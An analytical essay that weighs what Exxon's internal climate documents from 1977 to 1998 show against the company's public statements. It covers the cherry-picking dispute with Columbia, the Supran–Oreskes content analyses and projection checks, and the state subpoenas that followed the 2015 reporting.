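Marvin Glaser's climate primer, *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect* (1982), is a good document for testing the three kinds of claim because both sides quote it. Glaser managed environmental affairs programmes at Exxon Research and Engineering. The primer's 15 recipients included David, Cohen, Hirsch and Duane LeVine. LeVine briefed the board seven years later.

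In his opening summary, Glaser gave a best estimate that doubling the then-current level of carbon dioxide could warm the planet by about 1.3 to 3.1°C (Climate Files, *1982 Memo to Exxon Management about CO2 Greenhouse Effect*). Using Exxon's energy forecasts, he expected the doubling around 2090. He also wrote, "There is currently no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming."

These two statements are compatible, because the first is a forecast for a century ahead and the second is about temperatures measured up to 1982. Average temperatures fluctuate naturally, and Glaser estimated that the planet would have to warm by about 0.5°C before anyone could distinguish the trend from the fluctuations. He thought this unlikely before 1995. If the models overestimated the warming, it might not be detectable before 2020.

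New York City filed Glaser's primer as the first exhibit to its complaint in a January 2018 climate lawsuit. Anderson listed six passages from it that Massachusetts had omitted. Both sides can fairly cite parts of the primer but can also overstate what those parts show.

| What Glaser wrote | Fair use | Use that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A doubling of carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C | Named managers had an estimate of substantial future warming | Exxon had measured warming in 1982 |
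| Nobody had unambiguous evidence of warming yet | In 1982 the warming was a prediction | Exxon's staff doubted that carbon dioxide would warm the planet |
| Limiting the effect would require major reductions in fossil fuel use | Managers knew what a remedy would mean for an oil company | Glaser recommended the reductions |
| Major changes in energy use would be premature | Managers had an argument for waiting | The argument was equally good in 1997 |
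| Staff should not distribute the paper outside Exxon | The company kept this paper from the public | The company was keeping the science secret |

The last row needs a qualification that critics usually leave out. In his cover letter, Glaser told staff they could use the material as a basis for discussing the subject with outsiders, as long as they did not hand over the document.

The primer supports a strong claim that Exxon knew about global warming. By mid-November 1982, Glaser had sent 15 named people an estimate of the warming and a statement that preventing it would mean burning much less fossil fuel. He had also sent them the reasons for doubt, which an honest account has to include. His range was lower than the 1.5 to 4.5°C that Cohen had reported two months earlier, so managers who had seen both papers had two estimates to choose from.

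The primer is a single document and may be more or less cautious than the rest, so it cannot support a claim about frequency. It is also very weak evidence of intent, because Glaser was explaining the subject to colleagues six years before anyone at Exxon is known to have drafted a public position that stressed uncertainty.

### Whether the early caution was normal

To judge caveats like Glaser's, Inside Climate News relied partly on scientists from the period who had described Exxon's early research as mainstream. The reporters also compared the memos with what outside scientists were publishing at the time.

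The most useful comparison is a 1977 report in which the US National Academy of Sciences called for "a lively sense of urgency" but accepted that uncertainty might reasonably make researchers and policymakers cautious. The Academy warned that if governments waited until they felt the effects, it would be too late. Black's warning that there were five to ten years before hard decisions and Knisely's advice to do more research immediately both fit that mixture of urgency and caution.

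The estimates also match. In December 1980, Shaw and his colleague Pat McCall estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would most likely cause 3°C of warming, plus or minus 1.5. Their main caveat, that the oceans might delay the warming by a few decades, came from an expert panel led by Jules Charney of MIT. They also mentioned estimates of about 0.25°C, which would have suited an oil company better. They did not adopt these, and added that the scientific community did not think highly of them.

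Several of the outsiders who praised Exxon's research had worked with the company, which might have made them generous. Martin Hoffert, a physicist at New York University, was a paid consultant on its climate models, and Taro Takahashi of Columbia collaborated on the tanker project. But their memories aren't the only evidence that the research was good. David Slade, who ran the Energy Department's carbon dioxide research, told Shaw in a May 1979 letter that Exxon's plans were "very responsible action", and other scientists reviewed the modelling papers before publication.

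Exxon's early caution was therefore not evidence of deceit, and its claim to have stayed within the mainstream holds for those years. They also give a baseline for the later change. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, called it certain that unrestrained emissions would warm the planet. In 1995 it found evidence of a "discernible human influence on climate". Exxon's public statements expressed more doubt as scientists became more certain.

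### The "Exxon Position" and the board presentation

Joseph Carlson, an Exxon public affairs manager, drafted the "Emphasize the uncertainty" memo of August 1988. According to Climate Files' *1988 Exxon Memo on the Greenhouse Effect*, he thought the greenhouse effect might become one of the most significant environmental issues of the 1990s and accepted that the main greenhouse gases came from fossil fuels. He also considered the climate models unreliable. He called his advice the "Exxon Position".

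Carlson's memo comes closer to showing intent than anything the scientists Cohen and Glaser wrote, because he was advising the company on what to say rather than reporting findings. But it is one manager's draft, and he said the science was uncertain, so his advice could have been sincere. The Los Angeles Times interviewed Carlson after he retired, but its article includes nothing from him on who approved the position.

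*Potential Enhanced Greenhouse Effects* (LeVine, 1989) contains the full script and slides of Duane LeVine's presentation to Exxon's board on 22 February 1989. He told the directors that greenhouse gases were increasing and that fossil fuels contributed most of the carbon dioxide. He gave the consensus prediction of 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming for a doubling, which he expected between 2030 and 2100. He also said that the warming so far was too slight to confirm the theory, and that the subject was "deeply imbedded in scientific uncertainty".

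LeVine did not recommend emphasising doubt in his script, although the Los Angeles Times reported that he wanted Exxon to do so and to tell the public that more science was needed before regulation. On his slide about Exxon's position, he recommended extending the science, taking costs into account, facing political realities, and supporting conservation, reforestation and limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Senate Budget Committee later put LeVine's "Extend the science" and Carlson's "emphasize the uncertainty" in one sentence, as if they were a single plan. The two men wrote six months apart, and only LeVine's text is known to have gone to the board.

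LeVine did connect the need for research with the company's interests. Among the public's misconceptions, he listed the belief that scientists had done enough research, and he warned that it could lead to "premature limitations on fossil fuels". A critic can reasonably read this as a plan to use research as a reason for delay, but a manager who sincerely thought the science unfinished and the proposed limits too costly would write the same thing. The board's minutes or a director's account might show which reading is right, but the reporters had neither.

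Some Exxon staff read a more balanced account of the science than the public did. In an internal article the same year, Exxon's climate expert Brian Flannery attributed the uncertainty to incomplete understanding and missing data. He still concluded that science supported the idea of "a serious potential threat to climate", according to Climate Files' *1989 Exxon Mobil article on "Greenhouse Science"*. In 1990, the board stressed the uncertainty when it opposed a shareholder's proposal to cut emissions.

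### Planning for a warmer Arctic

According to the Los Angeles Times, Ken Croasdale's team used climate models from the Canadian Climate Centre and NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies to estimate how doubled carbon dioxide would affect the Beaufort Sea, north of Canada. They expected the season of open water, when companies could drill, to lengthen from two months to three and possibly five. Croasdale thought this could cut exploratory drilling and construction costs by 30 to 50 per cent. But higher seas, bigger waves and thawing ground could damage platforms, buildings and pipelines. The team reported its findings to Exxon offices in Houston and New Jersey.

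In 1999 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an annual meeting that climate projections were based on "completely unproven climate models" or on "sheer speculation". The Los Angeles Times noted that Exxon's leaders were dismissing the same models that Croasdale's team had used.

ExxonMobil's spokesman, Alan Jeffers, replied that the company's researchers had considered a wide range of scenarios, of which warming was just one. This is a good defence up to a point. An engineer who thinks the sea might rise has reason to raise a platform, because the extra height costs little compared with losing the platform. The planning therefore does not prove that Exxon's executives believed the forecasts, about which Croasdale himself was cautious.

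It does make "sheer speculation" hard to defend, since the Canadian subsidiary had spent six years applying these models to its operations. It also reveals a double standard, because Exxon treated a possible loss to its own property as reason enough to prepare but argued that governments should wait for more certainty before limiting emissions.

Mobil's designs and advertising offer an even closer comparison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Oil braced for global warming while it fought regulations*, in 1996 Mobil's engineers allowed for half a metre of sea level rise in their designs for a gas project off Nova Scotia. The next year, Mobil said in its advertising that scientists could not predict with certainty whether temperatures would rise at all. But Mobil was still separate from Exxon, so this is evidence about the industry, not about what Exxon's managers knew.

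### The public record, 1997 and 1998

Raymond's speech to the World Petroleum Congress in Beijing in October 1997 contains the clearest public statements to compare with the internal documents. He told the delegates that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. This was false, and it contradicted what Exxon's board had heard in 1989, when LeVine told the directors that the three warmest years on record had all been in the 1980s. Raymond had been on the board since 1984, although the script of LeVine's presentation does not list who attended.

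Raymond also called climate models "notoriously inaccurate". Exxon's researchers had discussed the models' weaknesses for years, but their own modelling had agreed with the consensus on how much warming to expect. His third argument was that waiting 20 years to act was unlikely to make much difference to temperatures by the middle of the 21st century. This is the closest of the three to the internal papers, since Glaser had also thought there was time for more study. But Glaser was writing in 1982, and thought about 1995 was the earliest anyone might detect the warming. By the time Raymond made his argument in 1997, that date had passed and the IPCC had reported a human influence, so the main reason for waiting had weakened.

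ExxonMobil's pamphlet *Global Climate Change Everyone's Debate* (1998) is a subtler example. It said that nearly all carbon dioxide emissions come from natural sources and only a small amount from burning fossil fuels. This is literally true, because oceans, plants and soils release far more carbon dioxide than people do. But they also absorb roughly as much as they release, so they do not explain the increase in the atmosphere. LeVine had told the board that fossil fuels contributed most of that increase. This contrast is better evidence of a gap between knowledge and public statements than most of Raymond's speech, because it concerns the cause of a measured increase and not a forecast.

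In 1998 a group working with the American Petroleum Institute drew up a plan to turn the public against the Kyoto Protocol. Its members included Randy Randol, Exxon's chief lobbyist, and Joe Walker, who handled public relations for the institute. They wrote that victory would come when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science" and those uncertainties had become part of the conventional wisdom. The New York Times obtained a leaked copy that year, so the plan was already public when reporters compared it with Exxon's internal documents in 2015.

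The plan is the closest thing in the published record to proof of intent, because it has a date, known participants and a stated goal. It proves that an Exxon lobbyist helped plan a campaign to make the public more doubtful about climate change, but it does not record who at Exxon approved his part. The planners wrote that nobody knew for sure whether the climate was changing or whether people had any influence on it, and the plan does not show whether they privately believed otherwise.

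In The New York Review of Books, leaders of the Rockefeller Family Fund, which had helped pay for the Columbia reporting, treated the whole sequence as deliberate deception. They compared it with the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. That reading is plausible, since Exxon's managers had the consensus estimate in 1982, the board heard it in 1989, and the lobbying began soon afterwards. But it remains an inference from documents that different people wrote for different purposes, and the papers that reveal more about the executives' motives became public only years later.

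## Answering the charge that the documents were cherry-picked

ExxonMobil accused the reporters of picking out damaging passages and ignoring the rest, but it did not claim that the documents were forgeries. The accusation deserves a proper answer because neither newsroom had a representative sample of the company's files.

### ExxonMobil's defence

ExxonMobil set out its position in a statement on 21 October 2015, between the first two Los Angeles Times articles. Kenneth Cohen, its vice president of public and government affairs, said that activists had "deliberately cherry-picked statements" by employees to suggest that company researchers had reached definitive conclusions decades ago. He said they had ignored other statements in which the researchers recognised that the science was still developing, a view that "mirrored global understanding" at the time.

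The company's best evidence was its scientists' published work. The company counted more than 50 peer-reviewed papers, and the IPCC had chosen ExxonMobil scientists to help write its last four major reports. The company had also helped to fund climate research at MIT and Stanford. It would hardly have done all this if it had wanted to keep climate science quiet.

Kenneth Cohen was also right that Exxon's early researchers shared the uncertainty of other scientists at the time, and the series quoted some material selectively. For example, it made Roger Cohen and Werner Glass seem to disagree more in 1981 than they did. Contributors to Econlib, an economics website, extended the defence to the 1990s. They argued that Exxon's doubts about climate models were genuine and that climate modelling had always been problematic, and they quoted Gerald North, a Texas A&M climatologist who had consulted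 for the energy company Enron. If they are right, Lee Raymond may have been sincere when he attacked the models in 1997, but that would not explain why he told the same audience that the earth had cooled.

The published papers do not answer the main allegation, that the company told the public something different. The leaders of the Rockefeller Family Fund argued in The New York Review of Books that almost nobody outside the field would have known of papers in specialised journals, whereas the company's advertisements and speeches reached a much wider audience. They also speculated that Exxon had hoped the papers would protect it if anyone discovered its denial campaign.

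ExxonMobil also responded by publishing documents itself. On 2 October, ExxonMobil (2015) said it had made most of the documents behind the Inside Climate News series publicly available. It later invited readers to "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind." But most of the internal papers it posted were already online at Inside Climate News. Readers could check the reporters' quotations against the full text, but they could not tell whether the reporters had a fair selection, because only the company could open the rest of its files.

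### The letter to Columbia

On 20 November 2015, Kenneth Cohen sent a six-page letter to Lee Bollinger, Columbia's president. He treated the articles as academic research and accused the reporters of breaking the university's rules against omitting or manipulating data. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists (2015), he copied the letter to Columbia's trustees and asked to discuss "the possible remedies available to us". He also mentioned the company's long and productive relationship with the university, to which ExxonMobil had given $219,000 the year before. He did not threaten to end that relationship, but a university president could easily have read the letter as a threat to do so.

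Bollinger asked Steve Coll, the dean of the journalism school, to reply. Coll's six-page letter of 1 December is publicly available mainly through press accounts. The fullest is by InsideClimate News, which was itself a party to the dispute. Coll's main point was that ExxonMobil disputed the articles' emphasis but had not identified any factual errors.

Some of the complaints were easy to answer. Kenneth Cohen wrote that the company had only a day to respond to one article, but the emails confirmed that Susanne Rust had sent her questions a month before. He also implied that the two newsrooms had colluded, but in the same letter he complained that Rust had openly expressed contempt for Inside Climate News to his staff, which would make collusion unlikely.

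He had a better case on Duane LeVine's 1989 presentation to the board, which he said the reporters had wilfully misread as a plan to sow doubt. Coll replied that LeVine opened by describing the science as uncertain but then listed many things that Exxon's scientists could estimate reliably. Coll was correct, but his reply does not answer the whole complaint, because LeVine's script does not contain the advice to emphasise doubt that the Los Angeles Times attributed to him.

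Neither side backed down. Coll told Folkenflik that ExxonMobil had crossed a line from advocacy into "a kind of harassment". Alan Jeffers, the company's spokesman, said ExxonMobil stood by the letter and did not consider its concerns resolved, according to Quartz's *A Columbia University dean says ExxonMobil's ethics allegations against the school*. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Criticized ICN Stories Publicly, But Privately, Didn't Dispute The Findings* later revealed that a member of the company's staff had privately written of the outlet's rival series that "we actually don't dispute much of what these stories report".

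### How a reporter approached the Arctic engineers

The most serious personal accusation was against Sara Jerving, one of the reporters on the Arctic article. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Columbia University Deliberately 'Distorted' Docs, Interviews To Smear Exxon* quoted the letter at length. According to Kenneth Cohen, people quoted in the article had told the company that Jerving presented herself as a Columbia Arctic researcher and did not mention the journalism school, and several said they would not have spoken to her if she had been open about her research.

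Coll read Jerving's emails requesting interviews and found that she had consistently identified herself as a journalist. Years later, House Oversight Committee Democrats also released emails that Arctic engineers had sent each other in the week after the article appeared. In one, engineer Dan Masterson sent Ken Croasdale his diary entry for 25 March 2015, which described Jerving as a postgraduate journalism student at Columbia. He had written the entry more than six months before there was any dispute, so he had no reason to slant it.

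Croasdale instead complained to another engineer, Peter Noble, that Jerving had indicated she was researching the history of Arctic operations in Canada. He learned only from a note to the article that her group was comparing what ExxonMobil said in public with what it did internally. If he had known, he might have refused to see her or set conditions. Masterson also said that Jerving never mentioned the article or the group, and that he would have ended the interview if she had persisted with questions about global warming.

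Croasdale had a reason to stress in these emails that Jerving had misled him, since he wrote that he was "in damage control mode with ExxonMobil". Even so, he conceded that everything she quoted was in the public record.

Masterson's diary contradicts the claim that Jerving hid her profession, at least in his case. But she seems to have described a broad historical subject to both men without telling them the question she was investigating. Reporters often do this because a source who knows the question may refuse to talk, and both engineers said afterwards that they might have refused. Her approach gave the company a legitimate grievance, but it has little bearing on the article's accuracy, since Croasdale's remarks on warming came from talks he had given in 1991 and 1992.

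### Who paid, and for what

ExxonMobil had a stronger case about funding. Six outside organisations supported the Columbia project, including the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which campaigned against fossil fuels. The Los Angeles Times credited the project but did not name any of its funders in the articles. It added the information online after the complaint became public.

A spokeswoman for the newspaper said the project's website had listed the funders, but Columbia Journalism Review found that the list went up on 6 November, after both articles had appeared. Rust blamed bureaucratic inertia. Jeffers fairly said that readers might have evaluated the articles differently if they had known who paid for them.

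The Rockefeller Family Fund later explained in The New York Review of Books that it had helped pay for the Columbia team to find out what Exxon and other American oil companies had known about climate science, and when. The other funders included the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a separate charity. The Family Fund's leaders reasoned that a company as sophisticated as Exxon must have known the difference between its own propaganda and the science, and they hoped that proof of this would build support for strong climate policies.

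The fund therefore had a theory and a political aim before the reporting began. Its director, Lee Wasserman, told Fortune (2016) that it had not targeted any specific company. Later that year, he and his co-author wrote that the investigation seemed promising because Exxon, in particular, had led the movement to deny the science. Both statements can be true if the grant covered the whole industry, but the fund clearly had Exxon in mind. It had also made grants to Inside Climate News, though it said it had not known about the Exxon series.

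ExxonMobil's web page *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) alleges much more than cherry-picking. It describes a coordinated campaign in which Rockefeller money bought "pay to play" news stories, and traces that campaign to a 2012 conference in La Jolla, California, where activists and lawyers discussed using racketeering laws against the company. It also cites a leaked memo about a January 2016 meeting at the Rockefeller Family Fund's offices, where one aim was to establish in the public's mind that ExxonMobil was a corrupt institution.

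The memo is good evidence that the funder was hostile, but the meeting took place after the articles appeared. Evidence that the funders controlled the reporting would have to show them choosing a document or changing a passage. Coll wrote that the funders had no influence over the work and that ExxonMobil's letter contained no information suggesting otherwise.

Even without interfering directly, a hostile funder can affect which company reporters investigate and which memos they look for, though it cannot change the contents of an authentic memo. Richard Tofel, then president of ProPublica, told Columbia Journalism Review that his newsroom accepted money for a general subject but not for specific stories, so that no donor knew about a story in advance. By the Rockefeller Family Fund's own account, the Columbia grant was close to what that rule prohibits. The best check on a funder's influence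 over selection is to count all the available documents, including those the company chose.

### Counting 187 documents

Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, historians of science at Harvard, took up the company's invitation to read everything. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, carried out a content analysis, which means coding many documents by fixed rules so that their positions can be counted and compared. They grouped 187 documents by how easily the public could see them:

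- 32 internal documents
- 72 peer-reviewed publications
- 47 other publications, such as conference papers, speeches and company pamphlets
- 36 advertorials, which are paid advertisements written and laid out like opinion articles, from The New York Times

Most of the publications came from the list that ExxonMobil had offered in its own defence.

The researchers looked for each document's position on whether global warming was real, human-caused, serious and solvable. On the first two points, they marked each relevant passage as acknowledging human-caused warming, doubting it or taking no position. A passage could acknowledge it explicitly, by calling people the main cause, or implicitly, by assuming that greenhouse gases cause warming. Doubt meant treating either the warming or the human contribution as uncertain. They then gave each document an overall position, with a mixed category for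 documents that both acknowledged and doubted human-caused warming.

Honest scientists had doubts in 1980, so Supran and Oreskes allowed for reasonable doubt. In documents dated 1990 or earlier, they did not count doubt about whether the world was warming, and in those dated 1995 or earlier, they did not count doubt about human responsibility. The IPCC first reached these conclusions in 1990 and 1995, respectively.

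The allowance protects the company from being judged in hindsight, but it also increases the number of internal documents that appear to acknowledge warming. Under these rules, a 1982 paper that forecast warming but added that nobody had yet detected any would apparently count as simple acknowledgement, because the allowance disregards the doubt. Nearly all the internal documents date from 1995 or earlier, so a high score does not mean the memos expressed no doubt.

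One researcher coded all the documents, and both independently coded the same random sample of 36. They agreed on 93 per cent of the codes for whether warming was real and human-caused. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when coders agree perfectly, was 0.84. They agreed on 89 per cent of the documents' overall positions, with an alpha of 0.85. The lowest alpha, 0.77, was for overall positions on how serious warming would be.

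These scores show that the two coders applied the rules consistently, but not that they were neutral. ExxonMobil points out that Oreskes attended the La Jolla conference and wrote in 2015 that Exxon had deliberately misled the public. The test would have been stronger if coders with no stake in the answer had worked from texts without dates or company names.

In 2017, Supran and Oreskes found that, among documents that took a position, 83 per cent of peer-reviewed papers and 80 per cent of internal documents acknowledged that warming was real and human-caused. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, and 81 per cent expressed doubt. They concluded that ExxonMobil had contributed to climate science through its scientists' papers but had misled the public in its advertising.

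### ExxonMobil's objections and the corrected figures

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a comment on the study in the same journal. Supran and Oreskes (2020) addressed his three main objections in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*.

Swarup said the study had covered less than 3 per cent of the available advertorials in The New York Times. The authors answered that most of these had nothing to do with climate change, but acknowledged missing some relevant ones. The objection was fair, because the 36 advertorials in the original study came from a collection compiled by PolluterWatch, a group critical of the industry.

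Supran and Oreskes filled the gap the same year in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020). They searched a newspaper archive for company advertisements containing any of 13 climate-related terms, and for advertisements mentioning the subject on Thursdays, when Mobil usually ran its advertorials. Together, the original collection and the new searches contained 1,448 advertisements. Eight research assistants and one of the two authors removed the irrelevant ones, and Supran and Oreskes coded the remaining 267.

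The table combines the updated advertising figures with the original results for the other documents. In the third and fourth columns, the second number is how many documents took a position on that column's question. In the last column, it is how many took a position on any of the questions.

| Documents | Number examined | Acknowledged that warming was real and human-caused | Acknowledged that it was serious | Doubted that it was solvable |
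|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 32 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 3 of 21 |
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 39 of 47 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 48 |
| Other publications | 47 | 23 of 35 | 10 of 22 | 9 of 36 |
| Advertisements, 1989–2004 | 457 | 8 of 39 | 4 of 27 | 37 of 51 |
| Advertisements, all years | 1,448 | 23 of 61 | 5 of 29 | 45 of 77 |

A search that did not depend on what campaigners had saved raised the share of advertisements acknowledging human-caused warming from 12 to 21 per cent for 1989 to 2004, the years of the original study, and lowered the share expressing doubt from 81 to 72 per cent. The first collection had therefore exaggerated the contrast somewhat, but most of it remained.

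Across all years, 38 per cent of the advertisements acknowledged human-caused warming and 51 per cent expressed doubt about it. Much of the acknowledgement came after 2004, and 14 of the 15 advertisements that acknowledged it in that period did so only implicitly, mostly by discussing ways to reduce emissions.

The evidence is weaker on how serious warming would be. Of the 17 internal documents that took a position, only 6 acknowledged serious harm without expressing doubt, while 8 contained both acknowledgement and doubt. The difference between the four types of document narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The clearest contrast was in doubt that the problem could be solved at acceptable cost, which appeared in 58 per cent of the advertisements but only 14 per cent of the internal documents.

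Swarup's second objection was that the study blurred the distinction between Exxon and Mobil. The study's pre-merger advertorials were Mobil's, while its internal documents from that period were mainly Exxon's.

The authors replied that ExxonMobil inherited legal and moral responsibility for both companies, but even if it did, that does not establish what Mobil knew. Their better evidence was a 1983 Mobil status report, which said that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C and that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. The report also described considerable uncertainty, which the authors accepted as valid at the time. The distinction between the two companies does not matter for statements made after the merger. In 2000, ExxonMobil itself ran an advertisement dismissing a US government assessment of climate impacts as the product of unreliable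 models.

Swarup also cited a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf, of Cleveland State University, and said she had written it at ExxonMobil's request. Supran and Oreskes objected that he had not disclosed that the company paid her, or that it had commissioned the review to defend itself against lawsuits. ExxonMobil had also told members of the European Parliament that Neuendorf had refuted their study. Supran and Oreskes were right to demand disclosure, but the payment does not make her criticisms of their method wrong, and they barely addressed those criticisms in their reply. They had disclosed that their own 2017 study received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund.

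Supran and Oreskes noted that Swarup did not challenge any of their findings about the 187 original documents. This counts in the study's favour, because ExxonMobil had the originals and a strong incentive to find mistakes.

### Testing Exxon's projections against the temperature record

In 2023, Supran, Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf published *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* in Science. They checked the documents' numbers rather than judging what the wording implied, gathering every global warming projection they could find in the company's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. The company's scientists had modelled many of these themselves and taken the others from outside researchers.

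"Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections" compared the company scientists' projections with the temperatures that followed, first by date and then after adjusting for the difference between expected and actual carbon dioxide levels. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate. The average projected warming was 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched the projections of academic and government scientists within the margin of error.

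The paper also gave the projections a skill score, on which 100 per cent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no change in temperature. The company's models averaged 67 to 75 per cent, similar to the scores of independent models. Exxon's scientists had also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000.

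These results support Kenneth Cohen's claim that the company's research mirrored outside science. They also weaken the company's public position in the 1990s, because its executives disparaged climate models while its own scientists were reporting results as good as those of outside researchers. But a forecast's later accuracy does not show that managers believed it when they received it. The study also drew its internal projections from the same small set of documents as the 2017 paper.

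### What the unseen files could change

Of the 32 internal documents in the study, 28 were in the Inside Climate News collection. ExxonMobil had released 22 of the 32, and at least 18 of those were also in that collection. The company's release therefore added to the study at most four internal documents that the reporters did not already have.

ExxonMobil could search all its files, and memos telling managers that carbon dioxide was harmless would have been its best defence. It did not publish a batch of them, which suggests that there were few and helps to answer the cherry-picking charge. But the inference is only moderately strong, because New York subpoenaed the company in November 2015, and a company under investigation has other reasons to keep its files closed.

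The reporters' sources could also have skewed the selection. Former scientists were more likely to have kept modelling results than lobbying plans or advice from sceptical managers. Public affairs and legal staff probably had different papers. Nobody outside the company could say how many documents existed, or what fraction of them the 32 represented.

Also, of the 20 internal documents that took a position, only 4 were written between 1989 and 2004, when the company ran most of the advertisements that expressed doubt. The 80 per cent figure therefore mostly describes what Exxon's staff wrote before the campaign began. It is evidence of what the company had already learned, but little evidence of what managers were telling each other in 1997.

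Supran and Oreskes reported that the differences between the types of document were extremely unlikely to be due to chance. But their statistical test cannot correct for biased selection. If sources had kept mostly memos that accepted the science, the test would still show a statistically significant difference.

Sixteen of 20 internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming, but unseen files could lower that share. If those files contained another 13 documents that took a position and none acknowledged it, the share would fall below half. With 58 such documents, it would fall to that of the 1989 to 2004 advertisements. A research programme that lasted years could easily have produced that many memos.

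The claim that Exxon knew would still hold even if its managers had received a hundred unseen memos with predictions that carbon dioxide would cause little warming. An honest account would have to add that managers also received contrary advice, but it would not have to withdraw anything about what Roger Cohen told Natkin in 1982 or what LeVine told the board in 1989.

Enough contrary files would disprove a claim that most of Exxon's internal documents accepted human-caused warming, but the claim about advertising in The New York Times does not depend on the company's files. The researchers found the advertisements through a systematic search, so readers can compare the ads' wording with what the IPCC was saying in the same years.

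The unseen files could weaken or strengthen a claim of intent. If Raymond's own scientists had been sending him memos that rejected the climate models, his doubts in 1997 could have been sincere, though wrong. But the files could equally contain a record of executives agreeing to exaggerate the uncertainty.

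## Passing the findings to officials who can compel records

ExxonMobil controlled the rest of its files, and only a court, prosecutor or legislature could force it to release them. New York's attorney general issued a subpoena within seven weeks of the first article, and other officials followed. Some of the resulting lawsuits are still running eleven years later.

### What campaigners wanted in 2012

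The idea of using a subpoena predated the articles. In June 2012, two non-profit groups, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Climate Accountability Institute, convened about two dozen scientists, lawyers, historians and public opinion experts in La Jolla, California, to discuss what climate campaigners could learn from the lawsuits against tobacco companies. *Establishing Accountability for Climate Change Damages* (Shulman, 2012) summarised the discussion.

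The tobacco lawyers stressed the value of internal documents. Roberta Walburn had worked on Minnesota's 1994 case against Philip Morris and other companies, where her team planned from the start to obtain the industry's files through discovery and make them public. The state's attorney general backed the plan, though many of his colleagues mocked him for it, and the case eventually led to the disclosure of about 35 million pages. Her team could then show the jury what the companies had written instead of relying on its experts to win an argument about disease.

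Participants suspected that oil companies had similar files. They noted that Congress and grand juries could obtain documents without a lawsuit, and that "a single sympathetic state attorney general" might have substantial success. Stanton Glantz, who directed the online archive of tobacco documents, said the tobacco cases had begun with a small box of papers that lawyers used to force much wider discovery.

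The lawyers disagreed about the risks of suing. Some feared that losing a case would set a bad precedent, or that a lawsuit would provoke hostile legislators into weakening useful laws. Sharon Eubanks, who had prosecuted the federal racketeering case against the tobacco industry, thought a law should be used whatever the outcome, because even a failed case could inform the public. Glantz could not think of any tobacco lawsuit that had backfired.

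Before the 2015 reporting, the Alaskan village of Kivalina had sued ExxonMobil and other energy companies over coastal flooding. Its lawyer, Matt Pawa, planned to argue that the companies had distorted the truth about climate change. A federal court dismissed the suit in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in September 2012.

### From article to subpoena

By 5 November 2015 the New York subpoena was public, and ExxonMobil announced a media call about it. This was 50 days after the first Inside Climate News article and 27 days after the first in the Los Angeles Times. *Court Rules Against NYAG in ExxonMobil Climate Change Disclosure Trial* (2019), a post on The D&O Diary, a blog about the liability of company directors, traces the investigation that Attorney General Eric Schneiderman opened to the Los Angeles Times report.

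Massachusetts followed in April 2016 with a civil investigative demand, the state's form of investigative subpoena. ExxonMobil asked a state court to set it aside, and the attorney general, Maura Healey, asked the same court to enforce it. Her office's *Appendix in Opposition to Petition and Emergency Motion of Exxon Mobil Corporation*, filed in August 2016, contained 61 exhibits, nine of which came directly from the 2015 reporting. They were the Los Angeles Times article on the Arctic, the entire Inside Climate News series, and seven documents from the Inside Climate News website, including Marvin Glaser's primer and Roger Cohen's memos.

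Melissa Hoffer, who ran the office's energy and environment bureau, swore that the documents were accurate copies of what Inside Climate News had made available. She did not have to prove that Exxon had written them, because an investigator with a good enough reason to ask can demand the originals from the company. Posting the documents therefore helped officials as well as readers. The Columbia team had not published its papers from Calgary, and the state attached only the team's article.

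The reporting was not enough on its own. Other exhibits listed petrol stations in Massachusetts and institutions that held Exxon shares, presumably to show that the company did business with people the office was supposed to protect. Hoffer also said that the office had issued several hundred such demands since 2013, which helped answer the charge that it had singled out ExxonMobil.

In 2016, the attorneys general of California and the Virgin Islands also opened investigations, and thirteen more said they were considering it, according to The New York Review of Books. That August, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, began examining how ExxonMobil valued its assets as governments committed to cutting emissions. The SEC closed that inquiry in August 2018 without recommending action against the company.

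### How much the reporting caused

ExxonMobil and its defenders regard the inquiries as the result of a plan made in La Jolla. Three days after news of the New York subpoena, Bergkamp (2015), in *Accountability for Climate Change Damages*, called the workshop summary a disturbing account of a movement trying to manipulate public opinion and use the law for its cause. He had grounds for this, because the participants discussed how to combine lawsuits with a persuasive public story and considered using a state attorney general three years before one acted.

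Michael MacCracken, the climate scientist who told Inside Climate News in 2015 about Exxon's early work with the government, had attended the workshop. His attendance does not show that the workshop directed the reporters to Exxon, because he knew about Exxon's work from his own years in federal research, and Inside Climate News had started by looking at several companies.

The timing suggests that the reporting made a difference. The New York subpoena came almost three and a half years after the workshop but only seven weeks after the first article. In 2012 the campaigners had a method and a motive, but they could only say that incriminating documents "may well exist". The reporters supplied actual documents, the equivalent of Glantz's small box.

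The reporting probably determined when the subpoenas came and provided much of the justification for them. It had less influence on what the officials eventually alleged. Investors had been asking ExxonMobil about climate risk since 2013, and New York built its case on the company's replies. The reporting's effect on the SEC is harder to judge, because neither newsroom focused mainly on asset valuation.

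### The company's countermeasures

ExxonMobil sued over the Virgin Islands subpoena, and in mid-2016 the territory withdrew the subpoena and the company dropped its suit. In June 2016 the company sued Healey in a federal court in Texas, and later added Schneiderman as a defendant. It argued that they were violating its First Amendment right to free speech by punishing it for its views on climate policy.

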